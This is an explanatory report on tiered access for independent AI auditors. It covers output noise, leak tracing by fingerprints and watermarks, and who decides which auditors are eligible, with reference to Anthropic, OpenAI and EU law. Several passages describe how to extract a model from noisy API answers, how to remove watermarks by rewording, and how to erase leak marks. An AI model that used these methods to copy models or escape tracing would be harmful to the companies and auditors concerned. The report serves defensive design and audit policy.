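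None of the incidents above shows anyone extracting a model through an auditor tier. The large campaigns of 2026 went through public services. OpenAI says that the people who sought its models' reasoning manipulated the models' replies and did not break its encryption, compromise a database or gain direct access to stored conversations. Copiers would plausibly start with public services, since an ordinary account is much easier to get than an auditor's.

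The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that auditor tiers are safe, because few such tiers have existed and most are new. If there had been 30 engagements and every leak had become public, finding none would still be consistent with a leak rate of up to about 10% per engagement. Many leaks would also stay secret. Someone who copies a file from an auditor's laptop leaves no trace in the company's logs, and a competitor that learns a model's width has no reason to announce it. If the new defences on public services work as well as Anthropic reports, the past may also be a poor guide, because attackers who find it harder to harvest reasoning through ordinary accounts will have more reason to steal an auditor's login.

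## Pooling answers across tiers and tracing a leak

A company can also separate its tiers by accuracy. Everyone would receive the same kind of score, with more random noise added for lower tiers. The company could then make small, unique changes to each auditor's copy so that it could trace a leaked file to its recipient. No deployed auditor tier is known to use either method. Most of the research concerns datasets that an owner shares with several recipients, but much of it applies equally to a model's answers.

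### Why separate noise for each user fails

Suppose the bank's model gives an applicant a 72.3% probability of "decline", and the bank adds noise that averages zero. The variance of the noise (its average squared error) is 1 for auditors, 4 for a middle tier and 9 for the public, so typical errors are 1, 2 and 3 percentage points. The server draws new noise for each user. Averaging n answers with independent noise of variance σ² leaves a variance of

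σ²/n

Four middle-tier users who average their answers therefore reach 4/4 = 1, the auditor's level. Nine public users can do the same, and 36 public users would get a more accurate answer than the auditor's.

*Enabling Multi-level Trust in Privacy Preserving Data Mining* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2011) proves that the error in estimating the original data falls to zero as someone combines more copies with independent noise. People at different trust levels also gain by pooling their copies. In the paper's example, the original values have a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 1 for Alice and 4 for Bob. Alice's best estimate has an average squared error of 0.5 and Bob's has 0.8, but pooling their copies lowers the error to 0.44.

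The same thing happens when the owner hides categories instead of numbers. *Optimal Random Perturbation at Multiple Privacy Levels* (Xiao, Tao and Chen, 2009) considers a data owner who keeps each sensitive value with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with a random one. Alice's copy keeps 40% of the values and Bob's keeps 20%. Suppose a patient is equally likely to have any of 1,000 diseases, and both copies list the same one. Alice alone should be 40% confident that it is correct, and Bob 20%. Together they should be 99.4% confident, because two random replacements would almost never agree.

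Using one draw of noise and scaling it for each tier is even worse. If the auditor's error is −0.6 points, the auditor sees 71.7%. Doubling that error for the middle tier gives the right variance and an answer of 71.1%. But anyone with both answers can calculate the exact score, 2 × 71.7 − 71.1 = 72.3%.

### Noise that pooling cannot remove

The solution is to build each tier's answer from the one above it. The server draws noise for the auditor's answer, adds more noise to that answer to make the middle tier's, and adds more noise to the middle tier's answer to make the public's. Everyone in a tier gets the same draw.

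| Tier | How the server makes the answer | Variance added | Total variance | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | True score of 72.3, minus 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 71.7% |
| Middle | Auditor's answer, plus 1.9 | 3 | 4 | 73.6% |
| Public | Middle tier's answer, minus 2.7 | 5 | 9 | 70.9% |

Four middle-tier users who average their answers now get 73.6%, which each of them already had. Pooling across tiers doesn't help either. Call the three answers A, M and P. If the true score is x, the probability of seeing all three is

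p(A | x) × p(M | A) × p(P | M)

Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior probability of x and divides by the total over all possible scores. The last two factors do not contain x, so they cancel, leaving exactly what A alone would imply. If the pool has no auditor, the same argument shows that M alone is as informative as M and P together. Pooling answers about one applicant therefore gives no more information than the best single copy.

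This argument works for any distribution of noise, provided each new draw is independent of the true score and the earlier draws. Li and colleagues proved a version for bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise, and Xiao and colleagues proved one for random replacement. Both methods let the owner add recipients later. Suppose the bank had started with only the auditor and public tiers. To add the middle tier, it would start three-eighths of the way from the auditor's answer to the public one, at 71.4%, and add Gaussian noise with a variance of 1.875. If the bank drew the noise without regard to the public answer, people could get extra information by pooling the middle and public answers.

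Koufogiannis, Han and Pappas (2015), in *Gradual Release of Sensitive Data under Differential Privacy*, solved a related problem, in which an owner publishes a noisy number and later wants to release a more accurate one. In differential privacy, a parameter ε limits how much an answer can reveal, and a larger ε allows more accuracy. With the noise they use, the variance is 2/ε². An owner who has released an answer at ε = 1 and wants to reach a total of 2 could release another independent answer at ε = 1. Averaging the two would give a variance of 1, whereas a single release at ε = 2 would have a variance of 0.5.

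Koufogiannis and colleagues avoid this loss by correlating the two answers. In effect, the less accurate answer is the more accurate one with extra noise added three quarters of the time. The later, more accurate answer has a variance of 0.5, and the two together reveal no more than ε = 2 allows. One of their suggested uses is a social network that gives close friends, acquaintances and strangers different levels of accuracy.

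None of these results limits how many different inputs a group of users can query together. Ten middle-tier users can still combine their query budgets, even though they cannot make any single answer more precise by pooling.

### Repeated and near-identical queries

The noise has to stay the same whenever anyone sends the same input. If the server drew new noise for each query, one public user could ask about the same applicant 100 times and average the answers, reducing the variance from 9 to 0.09.

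The server can recompute the noise for each input instead of storing every draw. To do this, it puts the input and a secret key through a keyed hash, a function whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input and key, and generates the noise from the result. *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) uses such a hash to decide which of a model's answers to mark, so that all customers who send the same input get the same answer.

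However, changing the input slightly produces a different hash. A user could raise the applicant's income one penny at a time, get new noise with each query, and average the answers. Szyller and colleagues propose hashing a coarse version of the model's internal representation of the input, which small changes often don't affect. When they slightly altered marked images of handwritten digits, more than 85% kept both the same hash and the same predicted digit. They left this remedy out of their main experiments, and *DynaMarks* (2022) still lists groups of similar queries among the attacks that DAWN does not stop.

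If the bank adds the same noise to the scores of near-identical applications, users can't average it away as they could with independent noise, but they can cancel it by subtracting one score from another. For example, true scores of 72.3% and 72.5% might come back as 71.7% and 71.9%, which still differ by 0.2 percentage points. An attacker can use such differences to estimate the model's gradients.

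A copier doesn't need similar inputs. Near a probability of 50%, the public tier's typical error of 3 points is 0.12 in the logit. Fitting a logistic regression to 10,000 varied applications would give each weight to within about 0.12/√10,000 ≈ 0.001, if the features had a standard deviation of 1 and most probabilities were near 50%. Noise of this size is therefore much better at hiding an individual score than a simple model.

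A recipient may also be able to remove some of the noise from a single reply. For example, the bank's three probabilities should add up to 100%. If independent noise makes them add up to 103%, subtracting 1 point from each gives a better estimate, and correcting every reply this way reduces the variance of the noise by a third. Li and colleagues therefore require the noise to have the same correlations as the data.

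This matters far more for a language model because its logits lie in a subspace. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, someone who had mapped that subspace could remove about 96% of the variance of any independent noise added to the logits. Adding the noise to the hidden state instead would prevent this, but the replies would still reveal the model's width.

### Rounding and labels are simpler

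Rounded scores and labels avoid most of these difficulties, because the server computes them from the full answer. An auditor who has the exact score of 72.3% can work out that the public sees "70–80%" or "decline", so the public answer adds nothing. Koufogiannis and colleagues state the corresponding rule for differential privacy, which is that further processing of a private answer cannot weaken its guarantee. Pooling answers within a tier reveals nothing more either, since everyone gets the same band.

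Every band boundary in a coarser tier should also be a boundary in the finer tiers. Otherwise, if one tier saw 70–80% and another saw 65–75%, people who compared the two would know that the score was between 70% and 75%.

Combining noisy scores with exact labels can leak information too. Suppose the bank declines everyone whose exact score is above 50%. If an auditor receives a noisy score of 50.5% for an applicant the bank did not decline, the auditor learns that the exact score was 50% or lower. The bank could prevent this by computing the label from the noisy public score, but it would then decline some applicants because of random noise, so noise is better suited to scores used for study than to scores used for decisions about people.

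### Marking each auditor's copy

When auditors in a tier share the same noise, they receive identical answers, so the numbers in a leaked file can't identify who leaked it. *Collusion-Resilient Probabilistic Fingerprinting Scheme for Correlated Data* (Yilmaz and Ayday, 2020) explains that privacy requires the noise to be as similar as possible across copies, while tracing requires it to differ. As a compromise, its scheme makes a chosen fraction of the changes identical for everyone and the rest specific to each recipient. Raising that fraction improves privacy but makes tracing less reliable. *Privacy-Preserving Database Fingerprinting* (Ji, 2021) also combines privacy with tracing, and includes a method for limiting the total privacy loss when several recipients get marked copies.

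The simplest mark changes the last digits of a number. One auditor might receive 72.3104% and another 72.3107%. But a thief can round off those digits and still solve for the model's weights, so a useful mark has to change something the thief wants to keep.

Šarčević, Rauber and Mayer (2025), in *NCorr-FP*, replace some of the values in a table with other plausible values. To mark a copy for one recipient, the owner does the following:

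1. Generate a code for the recipient, a string of 128 or more zeros and ones.
2. Combine a secret key with each row's identifier to decide, seemingly at random, whether to mark the row, which column to change, and which bit of the code to hide there.
3. Flip that bit or leave it alone, again according to the key, so that ones and zeros are about equally common among the marks.
4. Find the rows most similar to this one, and divide their values in the chosen column into common and rare ones.
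5. Replace the original value with a common one to record a one, or a rare one to record a zero.

When a copy leaks, the owner uses the key to find the marked cells and checks whether each value is common or rare among similar rows. Each bit of the code appears in many rows, so the owner takes a majority vote on each bit, then compares the recovered code with every recipient's. The owner doesn't need the original table to do this.

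Šarčević and colleagues tested the scheme on a census table with 32,560 rows and 14 feature columns. They recovered every bit of the code from intact copies. With half the rows marked and a 128-bit code, they still recovered every bit after deleting 80% of the rows or 70% of the columns. At that setting, marking changed about 2% of the table's values. Classifiers trained on marked data lost at most 1.6 percentage points of accuracy.

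An audit file would be harder to mark than a census table. The auditor wrote the queries and would notice any change to them, so the company could alter only the model's answers. Šarčević and colleagues also found that each bit had to appear at least 16 times for reliable recovery. Because the scheme marks at most one value per row, a file of 400 answers could hold only 25 bits, and a 10,000-question benchmark could hold 625.

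### Recipients who compare copies

Two recipients can find some of the marks by comparing their files for differences, and can then average or replace those values. Šarčević and colleagues use Tardos codes, which overlap so that some marks are the same in both copies and comparing them doesn't reveal those marks. The code length needed grows with the square of the number of colluders, so resisting ten takes about 25 times as many bits as resisting two.

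The table shows their results for 20 recipients. Each range covers three ways of combining the copies.

| Colluders | Code length | Colluders identified | Accusations that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 bits | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 512 bits | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 1,024 bits | 72–82% | 0–7% |
| 10 | 1,024 bits | 27–32% | 3–13% |

The scheme works well against two or three colluders, which is probably a more realistic threat in an auditor tier than ten. Tracing two colluders would still require a file of at least 4,096 answers, since each of the 256 bits must appear 16 times. Finding all the colluders is not always possible. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) points out that a group can leak one member's copy unchanged, so there may be evidence against only that member.

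A false accusation could end an audit organisation's access to every company's models. Šarčević and colleagues report that the recipient with the highest score was always guilty in their tests, so a cautious company could accuse only that recipient. The company also knows all the codes, so it could plant an auditor's marks in a file and blame the auditor for leaking it. A neutral party could hold the codes to prevent this. *ZK-Trace* (2026) combines tracing with credential checks for shared models. An auditor tier could similarly link each mark to a login.

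### Marks in text and in copied models

Raw reasoning needs a different kind of mark. The provider can slightly favour certain words according to a secret pattern for each user. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) reports a method that identified the right user among 100,000 half the time, while wrongly flagging one unmarked text in a million. Those figures assume that nobody tampers with the text. In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that a copier can reword the answers before training on them, which removes such marks but keeps the knowledge.

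Zhou, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *PEMark*, instead hide the mark in the order of the fields in an API reply, so every number stays exact. Five fields can appear in 120 orders, more than enough to distinguish ten auditors. A thief could presumably erase the mark by sorting the fields alphabetically, so this method would be more useful against careless leaks than deliberate ones.

DAWN targets a thief who trains a copy on the answers and never publishes the file. Its keyed hash selects fewer than 0.5% of inputs, and the server returns a wrong label for each. A copy trained on the answers tends to memorise these mistakes. The owner can later query a suspect model with the inputs each customer sent and check for that customer's wrong labels. In tests of two extraction attacks on six image classifiers, the copies reproduced 71% to 100% of the mistakes, above the 50% that Szyller and colleagues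 required as proof.

Because everyone gets the same wrong label for the same input, customers who compare answers can't spot the marks. The owner identifies customers by which inputs they sent, but this would not distinguish auditors who all ran the same public benchmark. If colluders divide the queries among themselves, each has fewer marked answers, and the owner has to mark more inputs to identify them all. For one classifier, Szyller and colleagues calculated that the owner could identify 35 colluders while returning wrong labels for less than 1% of inputs. They also found that a thief with unlimited suitable data could remove the marks, for instance by training a second copy on the first copy's answers.

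### How noise and marks distort an audit

Noise and marks both make an auditor's measurements less precise. Even DAWN's rare mistakes could matter, because at their highest rate of 0.43% they would add one or two wrong decisions, on average, to a 400-application fairness test, and two were enough to change the verdict in the bank example.

Auditors can correct many results if the company tells them how much noise it has added. An average needs almost no correction, because noise with a variance of 1, averaged over 400 applicants, contributes a standard error of only 0.05 points. Auditors can correct the variance of the scores by subtracting the variance of the noise, so if the noisy scores have a variance of 26, the true variance is about 25.

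Auditors can correct for randomly replaced labels too. Suppose the bank keeps 90% of its labels and replaces the rest with one of the three at random, and 12% of the labels that an auditor receives are "decline". The true rate is about

(0.12 − 0.1/3) / 0.9 ≈ 9.6%

Xiao and colleagues designed their method so that each recipient's copy looks like the output of ordinary random replacement, so recipients can use existing tools for such corrections. Disclosing the amount of noise doesn't help a pool of users either, because the proof above assumes they know it. Only the individual draws have to stay secret. The company could similarly disclose what fraction of values it marks without saying which ones.

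Corrections work poorly for single cases. If the noise in a log-probability has a variance of 1, a typical error could make a rate of 1 in 10,000 look like anything from 1 in 27,000 to 1 in 3,700. Repeating the query returns the same number, so the auditor would have to go back to drawing samples. Noise could also hide the small differences in log-probabilities that reveal whether auditors and the public are getting the same model.

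A company could avoid most of this damage by giving auditors exact scores and adding noise only in the lower tiers. The proof still holds if the auditor's noise is zero. To trace leaks, the company could rely on the order of the fields. Alternatively, it could mark the saved files but let auditors look up exact values on a company device before they publish a finding that depends on a few cases.

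## Who decides who is eligible

All of these safeguards depend on a list of approved auditors, and at present the AI company being audited usually decides who is on it. A regulator could instead examine the model or appoint experts to do so. An accreditation body could approve audit organisations in advance and let companies choose among them. Or an independent gatekeeper could judge each researcher's application and require the company to provide access.

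| | Company | Regulator | Accreditation body | Independent gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest example | Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements | European Commission under the EU AI Act | Proposals and a voluntary standard | National authorities under the EU Digital Services Act |
| Main criteria | Expertise, independence and security, as the company interprets them | Expertise, and independence from every AI provider | A published standard | Research affiliation, independence from commercial interests, data security |
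| Appeal | An internal route for auditors it has already admitted | None for experts it doesn't appoint; companies can contest fines in court | Depends on the scheme | A quick procedure for the platform; ordinary national remedies for the researcher |
| Who pays | The auditor's donors or the company | Probably the public | Probably the audited company | The researcher's funders |
| Who may be left out | Critics and unknown groups | People with industry ties | Small or new organisations | Commercial firms and unaffiliated researchers |
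| Distorting incentive | Avoiding embarrassing findings | Avoiding political disputes | Keeping clients who pay fees | Avoiding work and disputes |

### How Anthropic and OpenAI choose

In its October announcement about independent evaluators, Anthropic says they need expertise in testing the most capable models, including knowing how such tests go wrong. They also need to be independent, so they shouldn't hold equity in Anthropic or depend on it financially or operationally. The criteria are sensible, but Anthropic itself decides who meets them.

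METR easily meets the financial criterion. It took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), although it received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. But Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is still too close to the company. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the legal standards for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw.

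Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had cited the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks as a precedent for embedded evaluators. The comparison is weakest on this point, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

Accenture, Anthropic's partner in building evaluation capacity, has annual revenue of about $70 billion and hardly depends on Anthropic, but it sells services built on Claude. Under a partnership announced in December 2025, about 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on Claude, and Anthropic said the two companies would jointly invest in a centre for designing new products for Accenture's clients. A damaging report on Claude could make those products harder to sell. When Anthropic announced the evaluation partnership, it acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent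 evaluation.

OpenAI approves individual people as well as organisations. Under the terms that Transluce published in November, OpenAI must review and approve each member of Transluce's embedded staff before the pilot starts, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. A company needs some control of this kind before it lets external auditors read its models' raw reasoning. But it could also use this power to exclude a researcher for criticising it in public, and outsiders would struggle to tell that this was the reason.

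OpenAI covers the cost of computing but does not pay Transluce or its staff. If the two disagree about access, redactions or other conditions, Transluce first goes to its contact at OpenAI. It can then appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take concerns directly to the committee. This is a better appeal route than most auditors have had, but the committee still belongs to the organisation under examination, and only people OpenAI has already admitted can use the route.

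### Who controls the report

A company's choice of auditor matters less if the company can't control what the auditor publishes. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI receives the report in advance and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may tell readers if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more serious. If the worst fault Transluce found were in an internal model, Transluce would report it to the Safety and Security Committee, which receives the unredacted findings, but could not tell the public.

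Apollo Research has somewhat different terms, which Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to the pilot.

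Anthropic has loosened its terms for METR's reviews. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic had the right to veto its publication or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. Under the October arrangement, Anthropic can no longer veto METR's reports, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), an article on the French technology site Clubic.

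The November assessment was nevertheless much more heavily redacted. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR was free to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though readers still can't check the missing evidence. The earlier review relied only on a written report from Anthropic, while for the later one METR's staff worked inside the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. An auditor who sees more secrets will probably have more to leave out, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of a company's openness.

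The company also decides whom to invite next time. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027 but haven't finalised the details. Transluce may therefore be writing a critical report while negotiating for its next period of access. It won't necessarily soften its findings, but it is under pressure to do so even though it takes no money from OpenAI.

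### The September letter and the dispute over access

AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, proposed terms for such agreements. More than 100 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate; the heads of several evaluation organisations; Florian Tramèr, who led the 2016 study on stealing models through their APIs; and Stephen Casper, who led the paper on the limits of black-box audits.

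| What the letter asks for | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No ownership of the evaluator, other significant business or payment tied to findings | METR and Transluce take no payment; Accenture has other business with Anthropic |
| Several evaluation organisations with different expertise | OpenAI has named four; Anthropic works with METR, SecureBio and Accenture |
| Publication with only time-limited redactions, made for a short list of reasons | Both companies can redact; OpenAI also bars results about internal-only models |
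| Protection from retaliation, and funding that survives an unflattering report | Transluce's summary of its terms mentions neither |
| Access equal to that of senior staff who do comparable risk assessments | Anthropic describes METR's access as "employee-like"; Transluce says its own is not |

The evaluators who signed the letter have an interest in secure funding and wider access, so their letter isn't a neutral judgement of what audits need. But its conditions would also apply to them. Condition one would probably disqualify Accenture from evaluating Anthropic while Accenture sells products built on Claude.

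The last condition matters most for output tiers. If a company's own risk team can read logits, an embedded evaluator could too, without having to justify each field. The letter makes an exception only for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. This rule would be simpler to administer than a list of permitted outputs, but it gives up the principle that nobody gets more than their project requires.

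OpenAI announced its programme two months after the letter, and critics quickly compared it with Sam Altman's September promise of employee-like access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called the original promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly.

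OpenAI's Lama Ahmad replied that assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards existed for embedded evaluations, that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the list. No binding standards exist, but the letter had already proposed terms, and OpenAI didn't need an industry standard to keep its chief executive's public promise.

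Most of this dispute concerns conversations and internal messages. These affect what auditors ask for, because an auditor who has never heard of an internal test can't request its results. Von Arx similarly said that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

### When a regulator can demand access

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission a power that no invited auditor has. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, if the information a company has supplied isn't enough to establish whether it complies with the Act, or if the office is investigating systemic risks. Systemic risks are the Act's term for dangers from the most capable models that could affect the EU as a whole. An alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, could prompt such an investigation.

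The Commission can appoint experts to do the work. They must have suitable expertise, be able to work diligently and objectively, and be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. This independence requirement is broader than Anthropic's, which concerns ties to the company under evaluation. An expert paid by Google could presumably meet Anthropic's requirement but not the Commission's.

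The drawback is that many people who know these models well have worked for a company that makes them. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, written by three researchers OpenAI dismissed, describes their careers. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Jasmine Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research. The Commission would have to decide how long someone must have been out of the industry, since a lifetime bar would leave few candidates.

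Article 92 lets the Commission request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, along with the possible fines for refusal. Before asking for access, the AI Office can hold a structured discussion with the company about the company's own tests and safeguards.

This wording doesn't mention log-probabilities, logits or raw reasoning. The Act leaves the detailed arrangements, including how the Commission selects experts, to implementing rules. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, commented on a draft of those rules in April. The draft specified access to model weights and hosting infrastructure, inspection of the system's state, and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The institute welcomed this because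 tests through an API miss some risks and a clear list would make long legal battles less likely. Under the draft wording, a company would find it hard to deny the Commission access to logits that its own engineers could read.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must have adequate cybersecurity, and must delete the data when they no longer need it. The Act is stricter on deletion than the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025.

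Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin to enforce its rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance. In early December 2026, the enforcement power was only four months old, so it was too early to tell how often the Commission would use it or whether companies would contest it.

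Even if fully applied, Article 92 wouldn't supply routine audits, because it is meant for occasional investigations and the Commission chooses when to start one. A researcher with a good idea for a test has no right to be appointed, and the article offers no appeal. Since the experts act on the Commission's behalf, the public would presumably pay them, which would remove the company's financial influence. Political influence could remain, because most of the leading companies are American and a trade dispute with the United States might make the Commission reluctant to open a case.

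### What "appropriate" means in the EU code

In the EU, routine outside testing happens mainly under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories are expected to have qualified independent evaluators test models that may pose systemic risks, and to give those evaluators "appropriate" access.

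Its glossary defines a measure as "appropriate" if it is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether it follows best practice, represents the state of the art or goes beyond that. The right level of detail therefore depends on the test. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model plans sabotage plausibly needs its raw reasoning but does not need full logits. An evaluator who wants the probability of a very rare answer would need only a single log-probability for the whole answer.

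The definition doesn't specify who judges necessity when the evaluator and the company disagree. In practice the company decides first, because it appoints the evaluators, and the AI Office can question that decision later. Charnock and colleagues proposed their three access levels partly to make such decisions more predictable.

The code limits the company's choice of evaluators to those with expertise in the relevant risk, technical skill, suitable information security and a willingness to protect confidential information. But a company may go without outside evaluators if it can't find qualified ones despite an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then account for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk. A company that set its security requirements very high could reject every small applicant and rely on this exception.

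The rules are more favorable to auditors after release. Signatories should give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, to its chains of thought and to versions with the fewest safeguards. They should also publish their criteria for judging applications, which would at least let a rejected applicant argue that the company didn't follow them. Signatories promise not to retaliate against evaluators for their testing or published findings, provided they follow basic rules such as not deliberately disrupting the service.

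### A national authority that vets researchers

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, takes the decision away from the company. Article 40 covers very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher who wants internal data on, say, how a platform recommends videos to teenagers applies to a public authority called a Digital Services Coordinator. The process works as follows:

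1. The researcher describes the project, the data it needs, its funding and how the data will be protected. The application can go to the authority in the researcher's own country for a first assessment.
2. The authority in the country where the platform is established makes the final decision. For many of the largest platforms this is Ireland's media regulator.
3. If it approves, it sends the platform a reasoned request for the data.
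4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can object only that it doesn't have the data, or that providing access would create significant security vulnerabilities or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose another way to meet the request.
5. The authority decides on the objection within another 15 days.

Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. They must show that they need the data, be able to keep it secure, and commit to publishing their results free of charge. The authority can end a researcher's access if the researcher stops meeting these conditions.

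If a law applied the same procedure to AI models, a company that didn't want to release full logits would have to explain the risk and offer something else, whereas under provider choice it can simply refuse. The company might propose scores for just four answer choices, or an enclave that releases only a final result, and a neutral official would decide whether the substitute was good enough for the study.

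Article 40 gives platforms their own fast appeal procedure, while a refused researcher has to rely on whatever remedies national law provides. Researchers also have to find their own funding. The affiliation rule excludes many commercial evaluators, such as Accenture, but a nonprofit laboratory such as Transluce might qualify.

The detailed rules for vetted access took effect on 29 October 2025. The authority has up to 80 working days to decide on an application, so someone who applied on the first day could have waited until late February 2026, and an objection from the platform could have extended the wait. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week in total. A gatekeeper for AI audits would therefore have to approve people well in advance and then match them to models as they appeared.

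The clearest enforcement from that period concerned another part of Article 40, under which researchers apply directly to platforms for data that is already public. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok might have made this process too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. These cases are evidence that companies can frustrate outsiders when they handle the applications. They don't show that the national authorities do better, because those authorities don't vet applicants for public data.

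### Accreditation, and what it could certify

An accreditation body would vet an audit organisation once, and the organisation could then use that accreditation with many companies. An essay in Tech Policy Press on funding independent assessments recommends TÜV as a model, referring to the German inspection associations that began by inspecting steam boilers. It argues that governments should create trusted outside institutions before the first AI disaster.

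The closest thing to accreditation available now is AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. It requires, for example, that the company did not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator, and that the evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest. Evaluators complete the checklist about an assessment themselves and publish the answers, so AEF-1 is a disclosure standard, not accreditation. METR used it for its *Frontier Risk Report*, and Transluce will use it to report on its pilot at OpenAI.

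Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that even the disclosures have large gaps. The checklist covers whether staff currently work for the company or its direct competitors, but not a job they left last month, a consulting contract that just ended or a job offer they are considering. By contrast, the scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

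One of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job during the autumn assessment. The checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment, so anyone who read only that answer would have missed the talks. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures, which suggests that METR reported the talks even though the checklist question didn't require it.

Another weakness is that the rule against financial control covers only the company under evaluation, not its competitors. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar the assessment on that basis. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned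 it down. An assessor with links to both companies could face pressure in either direction, and in an output tier it might also pass one company's secrets to the other.

Bak-Coleman reports that two American heart associations let guideline panel members with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on related recommendations. A similar rule might work for audit teams. Someone with financial ties to a competitor could design tests but not read the raw outputs or sign the conclusions.

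Brundage and colleagues proposed a more ambitious framework in January 2026, with four AI Assurance Levels that range from audits over a limited period to continuous checks that could withstand deliberate deception. According to a summary by RockCyber, they recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and consider the third and fourth not yet feasible. An accreditation body could use such levels to decide which outputs an organisation may receive. For example, it might give raw reasoning to a group approved for the first level, but full logits only to groups with proven security for large files.

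The body would also need to know what a competent audit looks like, which may make accreditation premature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify unambiguously. An accreditor could still check an organisation's security, finances and staff rules, but certifying that it is good at finding scheming models would be much harder. A fixed list of approved methods might also exclude the people who are inventing better ones.

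Some American proposals would establish a legal process for approving auditors. California's Senate Bill 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. These organisations would have to show that they were independent of the industry, and the attorney general could withdraw the designation if they lost that independence. Developers of certified models would gain some protection against certain lawsuits. If developers can choose and pay their certifier, they would have an incentive to pick the one that grants certification most easily.

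Anthropic's draft bill for the US Congress, by contrast, would not require evaluators to have a licence. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026, and "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" (The Next Web, October 2026) reported the lack of a licence requirement. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Without licences, a new organisation could start work without waiting for official approval. But no public body could strike an evaluator off after a leak or a dishonest report, so its next client would have to find out about its record some other way.

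### Admitting a leaker or excluding a fault-finder

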